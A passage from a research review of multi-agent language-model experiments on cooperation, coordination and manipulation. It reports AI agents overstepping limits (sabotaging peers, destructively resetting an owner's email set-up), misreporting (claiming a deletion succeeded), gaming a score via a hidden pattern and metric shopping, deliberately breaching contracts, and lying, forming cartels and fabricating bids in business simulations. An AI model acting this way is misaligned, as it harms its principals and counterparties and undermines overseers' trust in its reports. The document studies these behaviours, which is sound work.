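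Sending a piece helps a peer and takes nothing from the sender, so an agent with any weight w above zero should prefer to send it. A perfectly selfish agent is indifferent, so the instruction should be enough to make it send. The best policy is also simple. Each agent requests every missing piece, sends whatever others request, and submits each task once it is complete. Each task takes one round to request pieces and another to submit, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time can finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program that followed this policy averaged 204.

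Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time to test whether agents were unwilling to cooperate or unable to. When requests are automatic, agents only have to answer and submit, so a poor result suggests they are withholding information. When answers are automatic, agents only have to request and submit, so a poor result suggests they can't organise their own work. The table gives each model's output as a percentage of the 204 tasks.

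| Model | No automation | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered its peers well but was poor at asking for what it needed. OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini asked well but answered poorly, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models withhold information. o3's written reasoning supports this conclusion. About 39% of the thoughts it recorded before acting contained language about withholding or bargaining, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In one thought, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the setting had no market.

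The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to help is much weaker. Without automation it answered 95% of requests, and only 0.1% of its thoughts contained such language. With automatic requests it still answered 77%, yet its output fell by two thirds. The system sends those requests to the listed holders every round, so the volume of messages may have overwhelmed it. In the same condition, o3-mini submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it already held every piece, and o3 only 43%. Selfishness can't explain these failures, because an agent that doesn't submit a finished task loses its own revenue. Automatic requests therefore don't isolate unwillingness as well as Yadav and colleagues intended.

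They also tried three remedies. Paying the sender \$1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of what a task earned, nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. Spelling out the best policy in three steps doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised DeepSeek-R1's by 78%. Hiding the other agents' revenues, the public messages and the agent's own earlier thoughts doubled GPT-4.1-mini's output, though only from 12 tasks to 25. The same change appeared to reduce Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%, but the margins of error overlap.

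Yadav and colleagues propose payments for unwilling models and explicit steps for incompetent ones. GPT-5-mini did badly when it had to answer requests, which under this scheme suggests it is unwilling, yet it gained more from the explicit steps than from the payment. One of the steps is to send information to agents who ask for it, so perhaps some models don't infer from "cooperate" that they should answer every request.

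General ability didn't predict performance, but eight models, all from 2025, are too few to rule out a connection. Larger groups completed a smaller share of the tasks that were possible. With twenty agents, the best policy completes about 400 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's output rose from 161 to 293, while DeepSeek-R1's stayed just over 80.

### When a warning costs the sender

Checking a colleague's plan for hazards takes effort, and the benefit mostly goes to the colleague. The economist Bengt Holmström showed that team members tend to make too little effort when they share the results but each bears a private burden that others can't observe. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turned this problem into a game in which two agents each choose from a list of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one. Looking deducts 0.10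 from that agent's score and means giving up a simple question of its own worth 0.35, but it can then post a warning. If both agents avoid the hazard and choose the best safe option, they score 0.65 each before the deduction for looking. Two agents that warn each other therefore end with 0.55 each, while two that stick to their own questions end with 0.35 each.

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded as a team in every game, Claude Opus 4.8 in 78%, Muse Spark 1.1 in 22% and Claude Fable 5 in none. The best of fourteen open-weight models succeeded in 27%, and eight never did. Agents that made random valid moves succeeded in 12%.

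Many of these teams failed for reasons other than refusing to pay. The small model Gemma-2-2B paid to look up the hazard in 78% of cases but got a useful warning to its peer in only 9%. Mistral NeMo rarely produced a move the program could read. Judged by team success alone, both models would have looked uncooperative.

In a separate test, Malenfant fixed the partner's behaviour and varied how much of the team's reward went to the agent being tested. The reward for success is worth 1 in total, so a share α of it is worth α. Looking up the hazard costs the fee k plus the forgone 0.35, so it pays a selfish agent only if

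α > 0.35 + k

With a fee of 0.10, paying benefits the agent only if its share is more than 45%. All five models that Malenfant tested could identify the choice that earned more at least 99.7% of the time, but not all of them acted on it. GPT-5.6 Sol never paid the fee when its share was just below the threshold and always paid when it was just above. Fable 5 paid in 98% of the cases where doing so left it worse off, and Opus 4.8 in 46%. In some of their explanations, they acknowledged the loss but gave priority to keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice.

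Fable 5's generosity in a single, clearly stated choice was a poor guide to its behavior in the full game, where it had to investigate, write a warning and then make its own decision. It was the only frontier model whose teams never succeeded. It looked up the hazard in only 27% of cases and got a useful warning to its peer in 2%, and fewer than half of its outputs followed the required format.

A team can also score perfectly without anyone helping. Malenfant let Muse Spark revise its own prompts to raise its score. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, but the agents almost stopped looking up hazards. The new prompts relied on a pattern that Malenfant had deliberately built into the game without telling the agents, in which the option with the highest visible value was always unsafe. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when the lowest-valued option became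 the unsafe one. A different method, which gives credit for looking up a hazard only if it improves the result, produced prompts that succeeded every time in all three versions of the game.

### Dividing the work

Large teams of agents do well on work that splits into nearly independent parts. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all were given the same prompt. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. A comparison group of independent agents searched separate sections of code. Both groups ran on Claude Mythos Preview.

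The coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), or about 9.9 per million. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3.2 per million. However, the independent agents could search only the core directories of each program, while the coordinating agents could search anywhere and found roughly half of their flaws outside the core. Counting only flaws in the core lowers the coordinating agents' rate to about 4.9 per million, which Anthropic considers comparable. The remaining difference is hard to interpret because the lower rate still includes tokens used outside the core, so it understates how efficiently the coordinating agents searched the core. The independent agents' rate is also based on only 21 flaws.

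Coordination still changed what the agents found. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the coordinating agents missed nine that the independent ones caught. The coordinating agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that such specialisation will eventually beat uncoordinated search, but the experiment doesn't yet show a clear advantage per token.

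None of these agents depended on another's work. Agents building software usually depend on each other more. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. According to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026), they produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for about \$20,000. While there were many separate faults to fix, each agent could take a different one. But when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, they faced one large task. Anthropic reports that every agent ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

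To study this kind of dependence, Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend twelve hours building a text-based fantasy game. It recorded how many of their pull requests (proposed changes) were merged into the shared code. For each agent, it also measured how much of the content in the files that agent worked on came from other agents, giving more weight to files the agent had contributed more to.

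In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they merged few of them into the game. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and merged most of their changes.

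Keeping to separate files is a sensible way to avoid conflicts, and human teams often do it too, but it works only if the files fit together. Telling agents which teams to form, or appointing one of them as chief executive, made little difference. Sonnet 5 showed better teamwork, but all the games were poor, with confusing interfaces and steep learning curves. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in game design, which better coordination wouldn't fix.

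### Every agent with the same idea

Unlike the two agents choosing a file format in an earlier example, agents dividing up work need to make different choices, which is harder for copies of the same model. Suppose two agents must each pick one of two faults to repair. If they reason identically from identical information, they will always pick the same fault, whereas if each tossed a coin, they would do so only half the time. Concern for the other agent doesn't help, because both already want to split the work.

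Anthropic saw many clashes like this. When 30 agents started on an early version of the fantasy game at the same moment, 18 of them created a branch (a separate working copy of the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In several runs, agents free to write fiction about anything gave their first stories the same title. When the agents in a group each had to make something impressive, more than half chose one of two projects. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have talked to one another.

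Acting alike did more damage when agents shared a limited resource. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. Asking often is a reasonable way to get a job through if nobody else does it. A selfish agent would also ask often, so the result doesn't show whether the agents disregarded one another or failed to foresee what the others would do. Goodwill would have helped only if an agent realised that its peers were about to do the same thing.

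The agents in these experiments were all Claude models with much the same instructions, and Anthropic expects more variety among agents with different histories and developers. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on common rules. Random delays or different starting instructions might also help by giving identical agents a reason to act differently. But similarity can also help agents coordinate, as in Anthropic's pricing game, where it made it easier for sellers to match one another's prices.

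### Separate requests for the same code

Most of these teams had one goal, but agents that work for different principals may not even know about each other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents whose users want different changes to the same program. One user might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters, while the other wants the option of sorting it in reverse. One programmer could easily make both changes, but two agents that each rewrite the same line will produce versions that don't combine.

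The researchers call such requests contradictory, although a joint solution always exists. In their complementary tasks, the two changes affect different code but must fit together, for example when one agent writes a function that the other agent's code will use. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both users in 35 complementary and 50 contradictory tasks.

| Arrangement | Complementary | Contradictory |
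|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 86% | 62% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 77% | 54% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 57% | 16% |
| Two at once, each told that the other exists | 60% | 26% |
| Two at once, able to send messages | 63% | 20% |
| Two at once, with messages and each other's requests | 83% | 56% |

One agent could solve most of the tasks, so a lack of programming skill doesn't explain the low scores in the middle rows. When the agents worked at the same time on contradictory tasks, in 58% of the failures each agent's code passed its own user's tests, but no combination of the two passed both users' tests. Messages alone had no statistically significant effect for Opus 4.8, though they brought small gains for the open-weight models in the study.

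The agents' conversations were mostly sensible. On contradictory tasks, 88% of them dealt with the code in dispute, and 59% reached a concrete agreement. But agents mainly checked for messages at the start and end of their work, so they read only 21–23% of their messages before making their first edit and never read about a third. Some pairs agreed on a correct design but still failed because each agent left the merging to the other, or because they changed details such as variable names and the order of lines. Mediratta and colleagues note that the agents often tried to keep their commitments but failed.

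An earlier test with older models found more broken promises. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks in which each agent had to add its own feature to the same program. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent adding both features. Messages reduced conflicting edits but didn't raise the success rate. Agents sent vague or late messages, ignored direct questions, broke agreements and were wrong about what their partners were doing. Khatua and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of social intelligence, meaning the ability to understand and coordinate with others.

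In the study by Mediratta and colleagues, agents benefited far more from knowing exactly what the other user wanted than from being able to ask. Agents with that knowledge usually agreed on who would edit the disputed code. Pairs that agreed succeeded in 61% of cases, compared with 29% for the rest, although agreement may also have been easier on easier tasks. In 15% of the conversations, one agent did all the work and the other withdrew, which defeats the purpose of having two agents. More information didn't always help. Agents that took turns overwrote the previous agent's work in 30% of handovers when they could see who had made earlier edits, compared with 15% when they saw only the current code. They often treated the other agent's edits as failed attempts at their own task.

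These tasks were chosen because they require coordination, so the scores don't show how often such conflicts arise in practice. Coordination problems also appear outside programming. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four environments in which simulated users shared something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

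The best remedy depended on the task. A designated leader and clear priorities helped agents share a budget. For food orders, Paliskara and colleagues stopped agents from placing an order until they had read their messages, which fixed more failed orders than retrying did. This rule doesn't change how much agents care about each other, but it addresses the same problem that Mediratta and colleagues found in programming, where agents wrote useful messages that their partners read too late. Reading a message isn't always enough, since Anthropic's groups often overlooked a decisive fact that only one member knew.

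### Conflicting instructions

Sometimes no solution can satisfy every agent. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same working program in a different programming language. Only one version could run on the shared server, and none of the agents knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes for each Claude model, each lasting up to four hours.

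Agents from every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other. They shut down one another's programs, blocked one another's access and disguised their own activity. Nobody had told them to harm a peer. Each was trying to finish its user's task and mistook conflicting instructions for hostility, so its effort to help its user led it to attack its peers. An agent's record of helping its own user would not have revealed this behaviour.

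Anthropic sorted the conflicts by how they ended. A conflict ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all the agents agreed on a resolution. The rest were unresolved. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were unresolved, while 98% of episodes with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the truces, agents removed their harmful code, left apology notes, explained the conflict and asked for a person to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly".

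The 98% figure describes how episodes ended more than what happened before. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force and then restored the others' access. Anthropic says that these models often lock out their peers before resolving a conflict productively, and that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. An agent that makes peace after an hour can still have done damage by then, particularly if people are using the system it disrupts.

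The source of the peacemaking is also unclear. A LessWrong post about the study, *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, raises the possibility that Anthropic deliberately trained Mythos 5 to cooperate. If the training included similar conflicts, the truce rate may be lower in unfamiliar ones. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with fewer safeguards. The same model can therefore settle nearly every conflict of this kind and still fail every time in Malenfant's warning game, so neither result measures a general ability to work with others.

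In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter by comparing how fast the program ran in each language, and agreed that the winner would take over the code. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but were likely to favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be "seen as metric shopping". It won, and the other two agents stopped following their users' instructions.

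The contest gave the agents an orderly end to a damaging fight, and Anthropic counted it as a truce. Whether it was good for their users depends on facts the agents didn't have. Suppose each user values the finished program at 10 in the requested language and 4 in another, and an endless fight is worth 0 to everyone. Any settlement is then worth 18 to the three users together (10 + 4 + 4). But if a program in the wrong language would break one losing user's other software, so that it is worth −20 to that user instead of 4, the total falls to −6 and the users would have been better off with the fight. The instructions look the same in both cases, so an agent can tell them apart only by asking its user before it agrees to be bound by the contest.

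## Adversarial tests: exploitation and manipulation of cooperative agents

In the team experiments, agents mostly got in each other's way unintentionally. Adversarial tests add a participant that tries to exploit the others' cooperation or use it against them.

An adversarial participant can exploit a cooperative agent, as when a supplier keeps a customer's advance payment and never delivers. It can also manipulate the agent by changing what the agent believes or does. For example, if a supplier persuades the customer's agent that the goods arrived last week, the agent may go on paying in good faith.

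Exploitation and manipulation require different defences. To limit exploitation, an agent has to notice when a partner defects and stop cooperating with it. It will stop only if its concern for others is below the exploitability threshold derived earlier. To resist manipulation, the agent has to judge which statements to believe, and it can do this badly even if it punishes every broken promise.

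### One defector in a shared fishery

*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured the damage one exploiter can do by placing a single defector among four agents in GovSim, the shared-resource simulation described earlier. The defector followed one of six strategies: quiet greed, false promises, threats, punishing others, grabbing first, or panic buying when the stock ran low.

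To make the defector effective, the researchers had a model write several complete plans before each simulation for what the defector should say and take in every round. A program discarded plans that broke the rules and scored the rest on how well they fitted the strategy, how much they would earn, how persuasive they were and how hard they would be to detect. After each round, the program revised the rest of the plan in light of the conversation.

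The table shows how many rounds the resource lasted, out of a maximum of 12, and the share of individual catches above the sustainable level. The figures with a defector are averages over the six strategies.

| Model | Rounds, no defector | Rounds, one defector | Overuse, no defector | Overuse, one defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 0% | 34% |
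| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 8% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 34% | 77% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 24% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 43% | 80% |

Only the two GPT models were perfectly stable without a defector, although Kulshreshtha and colleagues summarise their results as perfect stability among cooperative agents and collapse within one to seven rounds once a defector joins. The Llama and Mistral groups often ran out of fish without a defector, and Mistral 7B's groups did so in the first round with or without one.

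The overuse figures also suggest that the defector didn't do all the damage itself. It is one of four agents and makes about a quarter of the catches, so it can't account for much more than 25% overuse. The defector alone could explain GPT-5-mini's 17% but not Llama 3.3 70B's 77%. The other agents may have copied the defector or rushed to take their share before the fish ran out. They may also have kept to a quota that was safe when the lake was full but became excessive as the stock shrank.

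It's not clear that the defector gained from this. With GPT-4.1-mini, the average catch per agent fell from 120 units to about 48. If the three honest agents caught equal amounts, the reported inequality implies that the defector caught roughly 100 units and each of the others roughly 30. On that estimate, the defector harmed the others greatly and still caught less than the 120 units it would have caught by cooperating. An adversary trying to maximize its own catch would take a little too much for a long time, which the honest agents might find harder to notice. Consistent with this, groups lasted longer when the defector relied on false promises than when it was just greedy.

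The defector did much more damage when it planned carefully. Cooperative GPT-4.1-mini groups get 100 on a combined score of the group's health. A defector with a single unchecked plan lowered the score to 51, and one that chose the best of several checked plans lowered it to 23. Tests that use a crudely prompted defector may therefore make cooperative groups look safer than they are.

### Recent models as contract partners

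Cooperative agents in a fishery can't easily defend themselves, because a defector can take any fish they leave in the lake. But in a contract between two parties, either can stop performing when the other does. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) tested how recent models behave under such a contract. In its simulation, ContractSim, a customer and a supplier agree on a contract in ordinary language, such as one for catering, and then carry it out over eleven weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. Ingredient prices can change, food can spoil, and nobody enforces the contract.

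To measure how well models keep contracts, separately from how well they negotiate them, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol 180 ready-made contracts and paired each model with programmed partners. One program kept its side of the contract for as long as the model did. Another never paid or delivered anything.

The models were fairly hard to exploit. When the partner broke the contract first, the models broke it too in 89.5% to 100% of games, though some were slow to do so. As a supplier facing a customer that never paid, GPT-5.6 Sol spent nothing, while Gemini lost 11 points on average and Opus 5 lost 20. For comparison, Opus 5 earned 54 points as a supplier to an honest customer.

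They were much less reliable with partners that kept their word. As suppliers to an honest customer, Opus 5 broke the contract first in 42% of its games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Gemini in 16%. A program that tried to comply failed in only 3%, through bad luck. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke 90% of its contracts with honest suppliers, typically by withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. It ended with 366 points, against 344 for a program that paid in full.

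The models broke contracts about as often when the contracts were 95% likely to be achievable as when they were 55% likely, so difficulty doesn't explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' written reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the suppliers' as deliberate.

The withheld payment is an unusual test of prosociality because withholding moves money from the supplier to the customer without destroying any. A customer therefore gains by withholding unless the weight it puts on the supplier's payoff, w, is at least 1, meaning it values that payoff as much as its own. Customers normally pay such bills because they keep promises or fear consequences, and the simulation imposed no consequences. The researchers also instructed the models only to maximise their own utility. When the researchers told them not to break a contract first, or that they would deal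 with the same partner again, breach rates fell to between 3% and 13%. The models' earnings also fell, and with both additions suppliers earned substantially less than the program that complied.

In these contracts, the honest partner is more vulnerable than the model. A supplier that delivers everything before the last payment depends on the customer's honesty, because it can't retaliate once the game is over. In the fishery, the cooperative agents are vulnerable because they can't cut off one member of the group. Kulshreshtha and colleagues also used older and mostly smaller models, so the newer models' greater ability may explain part of the difference. A company that uses a recent model to buy supplies probably has more reason to worry that its agent will cheat suppliers than that it will keep paying a supplier that cheats.

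A cooperative agent can lose money for its principal by agreeing too readily, even if its partner keeps every promise. When language models negotiated contracts with one another, 159 of 162 negotiations ended in agreement, but 15% of the time a model accepted terms that left it worse off than no deal. In one environment with very uncertain supplies, only three of the nine model pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average.

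### One liar, and one member who knows better

Retaliation does little to protect an agent that doesn't notice a source is misleading it. Anthropic tested how Claude models handle such a source by having an agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a situation it couldn't observe. The agent relied on four scripted informants, each reporting on part of the situation. One lied at a fixed rate about matters that affected the decision. The reports overlapped, so the liar would eventually contradict an honest informant, but nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable.

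The researchers compared the models with two simple policies, one that averaged all the reports and one that ignored an informant once two others had contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' routing accuracy fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5's stayed near 0.85. Newer models generally came closer to the best possible score.

A second test reversed the problem. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as which person to hire, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but facts known only to individual members were enough to show which option was right. For example, everyone might know that one candidate has more experience, while only one member knows that this candidate invented a qualification. For the group to choose correctly, that member must realise that the fact matters and keep raising it, and the others must believe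 that member over the apparent consensus.

Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups of the other Claude models did so in only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every case, so the models could reason well enough, but the groups failed to combine their information and act on it. Agreement among peers can be persuasive outside experiments too, as in the attack on Hugging Face described in a later section.

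In both tests, an agent may find several sources that agree and one that disagrees. If it sides with the lone source with probability t, it is right with probability 1 − t when that source is lying and with probability t when that source holds the decisive fact.

| Probability of siding with the lone source | Right if it is lying | Right if it knows better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
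| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 90% | 50% |

If the two situations are equally common, no value of t does better than chance. Training an agent to be more suspicious in general would help it against liars but make it dismiss more colleagues who have noticed something important, and training it to be more trusting would do the opposite. Anthropic makes the same argument about turning a "simple dial".

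An agent can do better by treating the two cases differently, because the lying informant contradicts sources that have seen the same thing, while the well-informed colleague reports something nobody else has looked at. A sensible rule is to distrust a report that two independent observers contradict, but to take a report seriously if nobody else could have checked it. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so improving on one need not make an agent worse at the other.

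A liar can get around this rule by inventing facts nobody else can check, as the most damaging saboteurs did in the simulated market. The rule also depends on the observers being independent. If they all run on the same model, they may share a mistake and outvote the one source that is right.

People have institutions for such cases. Courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness, and people known to lie lose others' trust. Anthropic points out that agents typically have no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. It believes the models have learned in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but don't act on this unless prompted.

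Some evidence suggests that records of agents' past behaviour help. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had agents build up industry and armies, announce their next attacks and draw on a shared natural resource. The agents misled one another even without permission to lie. Permission increased bluffing and diversion more than it increased attacks on neighbours they had promised to leave alone. When agents could see how well their neighbours' past announcements had matched their actions, and how much of the resource remained, they depleted it less. However, the models in CoopEval made poor use of their partners' records.

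### Agents that help whoever asks

These tests use fixed rules and scripted liars, while a real adversary can try one approach after another. In February 2026, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) gave six agents their own email accounts, long-term memory, a chat server and nearly unrestricted control of a virtual machine. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and was its principal. Over two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to make them misbehave.

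The agents did most of what people other than their owners asked, as long as it didn't look harmful. They listed files, moved data and ran commands for people with no authority over them, even when a request had no obvious purpose and did nothing for the owner. One researcher blamed an agent for an earlier mistake, for which it apologised, and claimed to be short of time. The agent gave the researcher a list of 124 emails, most unrelated to that researcher, and then the full text of nine.

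Another agent refused a direct request for its owner's social security number, but when the researcher asked for the email that contained the number, it sent the whole email, including bank and medical details. The agent evidently judged the request by its wording without considering what the email would reveal.

In the most destructive case, an agent promised to keep a researcher's secret. The researcher emailed it a fictional password and later asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message, so it proposed resetting its entire email set-up and did so after the researcher had approved twice. The reset cut the agent off from its mailbox and destroyed an installation that had taken its owner a long time to get working. The agent had put a stranger's request above its owner's property, and it reported success even though the message remained on the email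 provider's server.

Cooperation between agents was also open to abuse. An outside researcher asked two agents to keep answering each other's messages, and they did so for about an hour before stopping by themselves. During that time they appeared to cooperate well, and even designed a protocol for working together, but neither owner had wanted this work and the owners paid for the computing.

In terms of the earlier formula, these agents gave a lot of weight to the requester and too little to the owner, who bore the consequences. Raising or lowering w for everyone wouldn't fix this, because the agent needs to know who has authority over it and who will bear the consequences of its actions. That is difficult when its only evidence of who is speaking is a name on a chat server. Mistakes can also last, because these agents could rewrite their own memory and operating instructions, so a false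 belief planted in one conversation may influence many later ones.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that these weaknesses exist, which takes only one clear example, so the study can't show how often such attacks succeed. They also let untrusted people talk to the agents directly, contrary to the guidance for OpenClaw, the software they used. Most of the manipulators were people, so the study provides less evidence about manipulation by other agents, although an agent could have made most of the same requests.

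### Should manipulated cooperation count?

Most experiments on cooperation report how often agents cooperate, and this figure doesn't distinguish an agent that chose to cooperate from one that somebody frightened or deceived. de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, argue that cooperation won by manipulation shouldn't count as success. They propose to multiply the cooperation rate by three other scores, each between 0 and 1:

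score = cooperation × autonomy × integrity × fairness

Autonomy here means freedom from outside pressure, integrity means freedom from false or exaggerated claims, and fairness means that the pressure doesn't fall mainly on one subgroup. Because the scores are multiplied together, losing half the agents' autonomy halves the total, and high cooperation can't make up for a very low score elsewhere.

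In a simulated network of 80 agents, Llama 3.3 70B designed a campaign every ten steps to make the agents more cooperative. The researchers added competing campaigns, most of which they designed to break their own rules against fear, exaggeration and excessive intensity. They then compared a system that picked the campaign that would raise cooperation most with one that enforced the rules and also weighed the risk of manipulation.

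| | No limits | Rules and risk weighing |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.873 | 0.770 |
| Autonomy | 0.867 | 0.985 |
| Integrity | 0.959 | 0.995 |
| Fairness | 0.888 | 0.982 |
| **Combined score** | **0.645** | **0.741** |

The limited system has the higher combined score, but nearly all of the difference comes from how the model defines autonomy. The 80 agents are equations, not language models. Exposure to a campaign makes an agent more likely to cooperate, and autonomy is defined as 1 minus 0.18 times the agents' average exposure, adjusted for each agent's susceptibility. A campaign that reaches more agents therefore automatically lowers autonomy, even if all its claims are true. Without the autonomy factor, the two systems score 0.74 and 0.75.

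The argument doesn't depend on the simulation. In the apple-harvesting game described earlier, the group's total payoff rose when a deceptive agent could make false promises, but those promises misled the agents who did the extra cleaning and, in effect, anyone they worked for.

An agent that changes its plan because a peer warned it of a real hazard is cooperating as its principal would want, so not all influence should count as a loss. A better test is whether the agent would still cooperate if it knew the relevant facts. The agent that heeded an accurate warning would pass this test, while the agents that cleaned up after false promises would fail it. To apply the test, researchers need to record what each agent believed as well as what it did.

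### The cost of making agents harder to exploit

Developers can train agents to resist adversaries, but in at least one case this seems to have made a model less honest. The evidence comes from Vending-Bench, a business simulation by the testing company Andon Labs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version in which an agent starts with \$500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The agent sets prices, handles disruptions and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are adversarial, and its score is its final bank balance. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing businesses.

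Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Claude models trained to withstand adversarial agents often lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in the Arena. An agent that treats a customer with a faulty snack like a supplier that invents a higher bid to push up its price has learned to be hard on everyone, not only on adversaries.

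Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that training the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and robustness against adversarial agents had inadvertently contributed to misbehaviour, including dishonesty. Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8, which didn't show the same misbehaviour in Vending-Bench 2 but fell for scammers more often and negotiated worse deals. These are the two models' final balances at two reasoning-effort settings.

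| | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | \$7,971 | \$10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | \$5,787 | \$2,992 |

More reasoning didn't make up for the missing training, since Opus 4.8 did worse at the higher reasoning setting. Scams may not explain the whole drop, because Andon Labs also saw unexpected failures of ability.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models did, and that testers found none of the deception or power-seeking they had seen before. Anthropic had removed training in both resisting adversaries and doing business, so the comparison can't show which did more to encourage dishonesty. Other differences between the models may also have mattered.

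Opus 4.8 also shows how much the meaning of "prosocial" depends on who benefits. Anthropic said at the model's release that it had reached "new highs" on measures of prosocial traits such as acting in the user's best interest. But an agent that pays a scammer leaves its user worse off, even if it means well. A good agent has to deal honestly with others and protect its user's money, and a measure of one can miss a decline in the other.

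OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 in the Arena while quoting real prices to suppliers and refunding every customer, although it too took part in price cartels. So an agent doesn't have to be dishonest to do well against tough opponents, at least in this simulation. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business ability without encouraging misconduct. Anderson sees a wider difficulty, because an agent that learns to resist other agents may also hold more tightly to its current goal and become harder for people to correct.

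Later Claude models regained the lost ability but also resumed the misconduct. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 invented a competing offer to pressure a supplier and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 then reached a record average balance of \$11,182 while fabricating supplier bids, breaking agreements with rivals and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

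Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 nevertheless ranks it as the company's most aligned model so far on its automated behavioural audit. Predictions based on that ranking would have been wrong about how Opus 5 treated suppliers, rivals and customers in this simulation.

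## Pricing and mutual-checking experiments: when cooperation becomes collusion

In the price cartels of Vending-Bench Arena, agents cooperated with their rivals at customers' expense. Researchers study this kind of cooperation with a pricing game named after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Several sellers with equal costs each set a price, and buyers take the lowest. Selfish sellers should therefore undercut each other until the price equals their cost, as in the earlier two-seller example.

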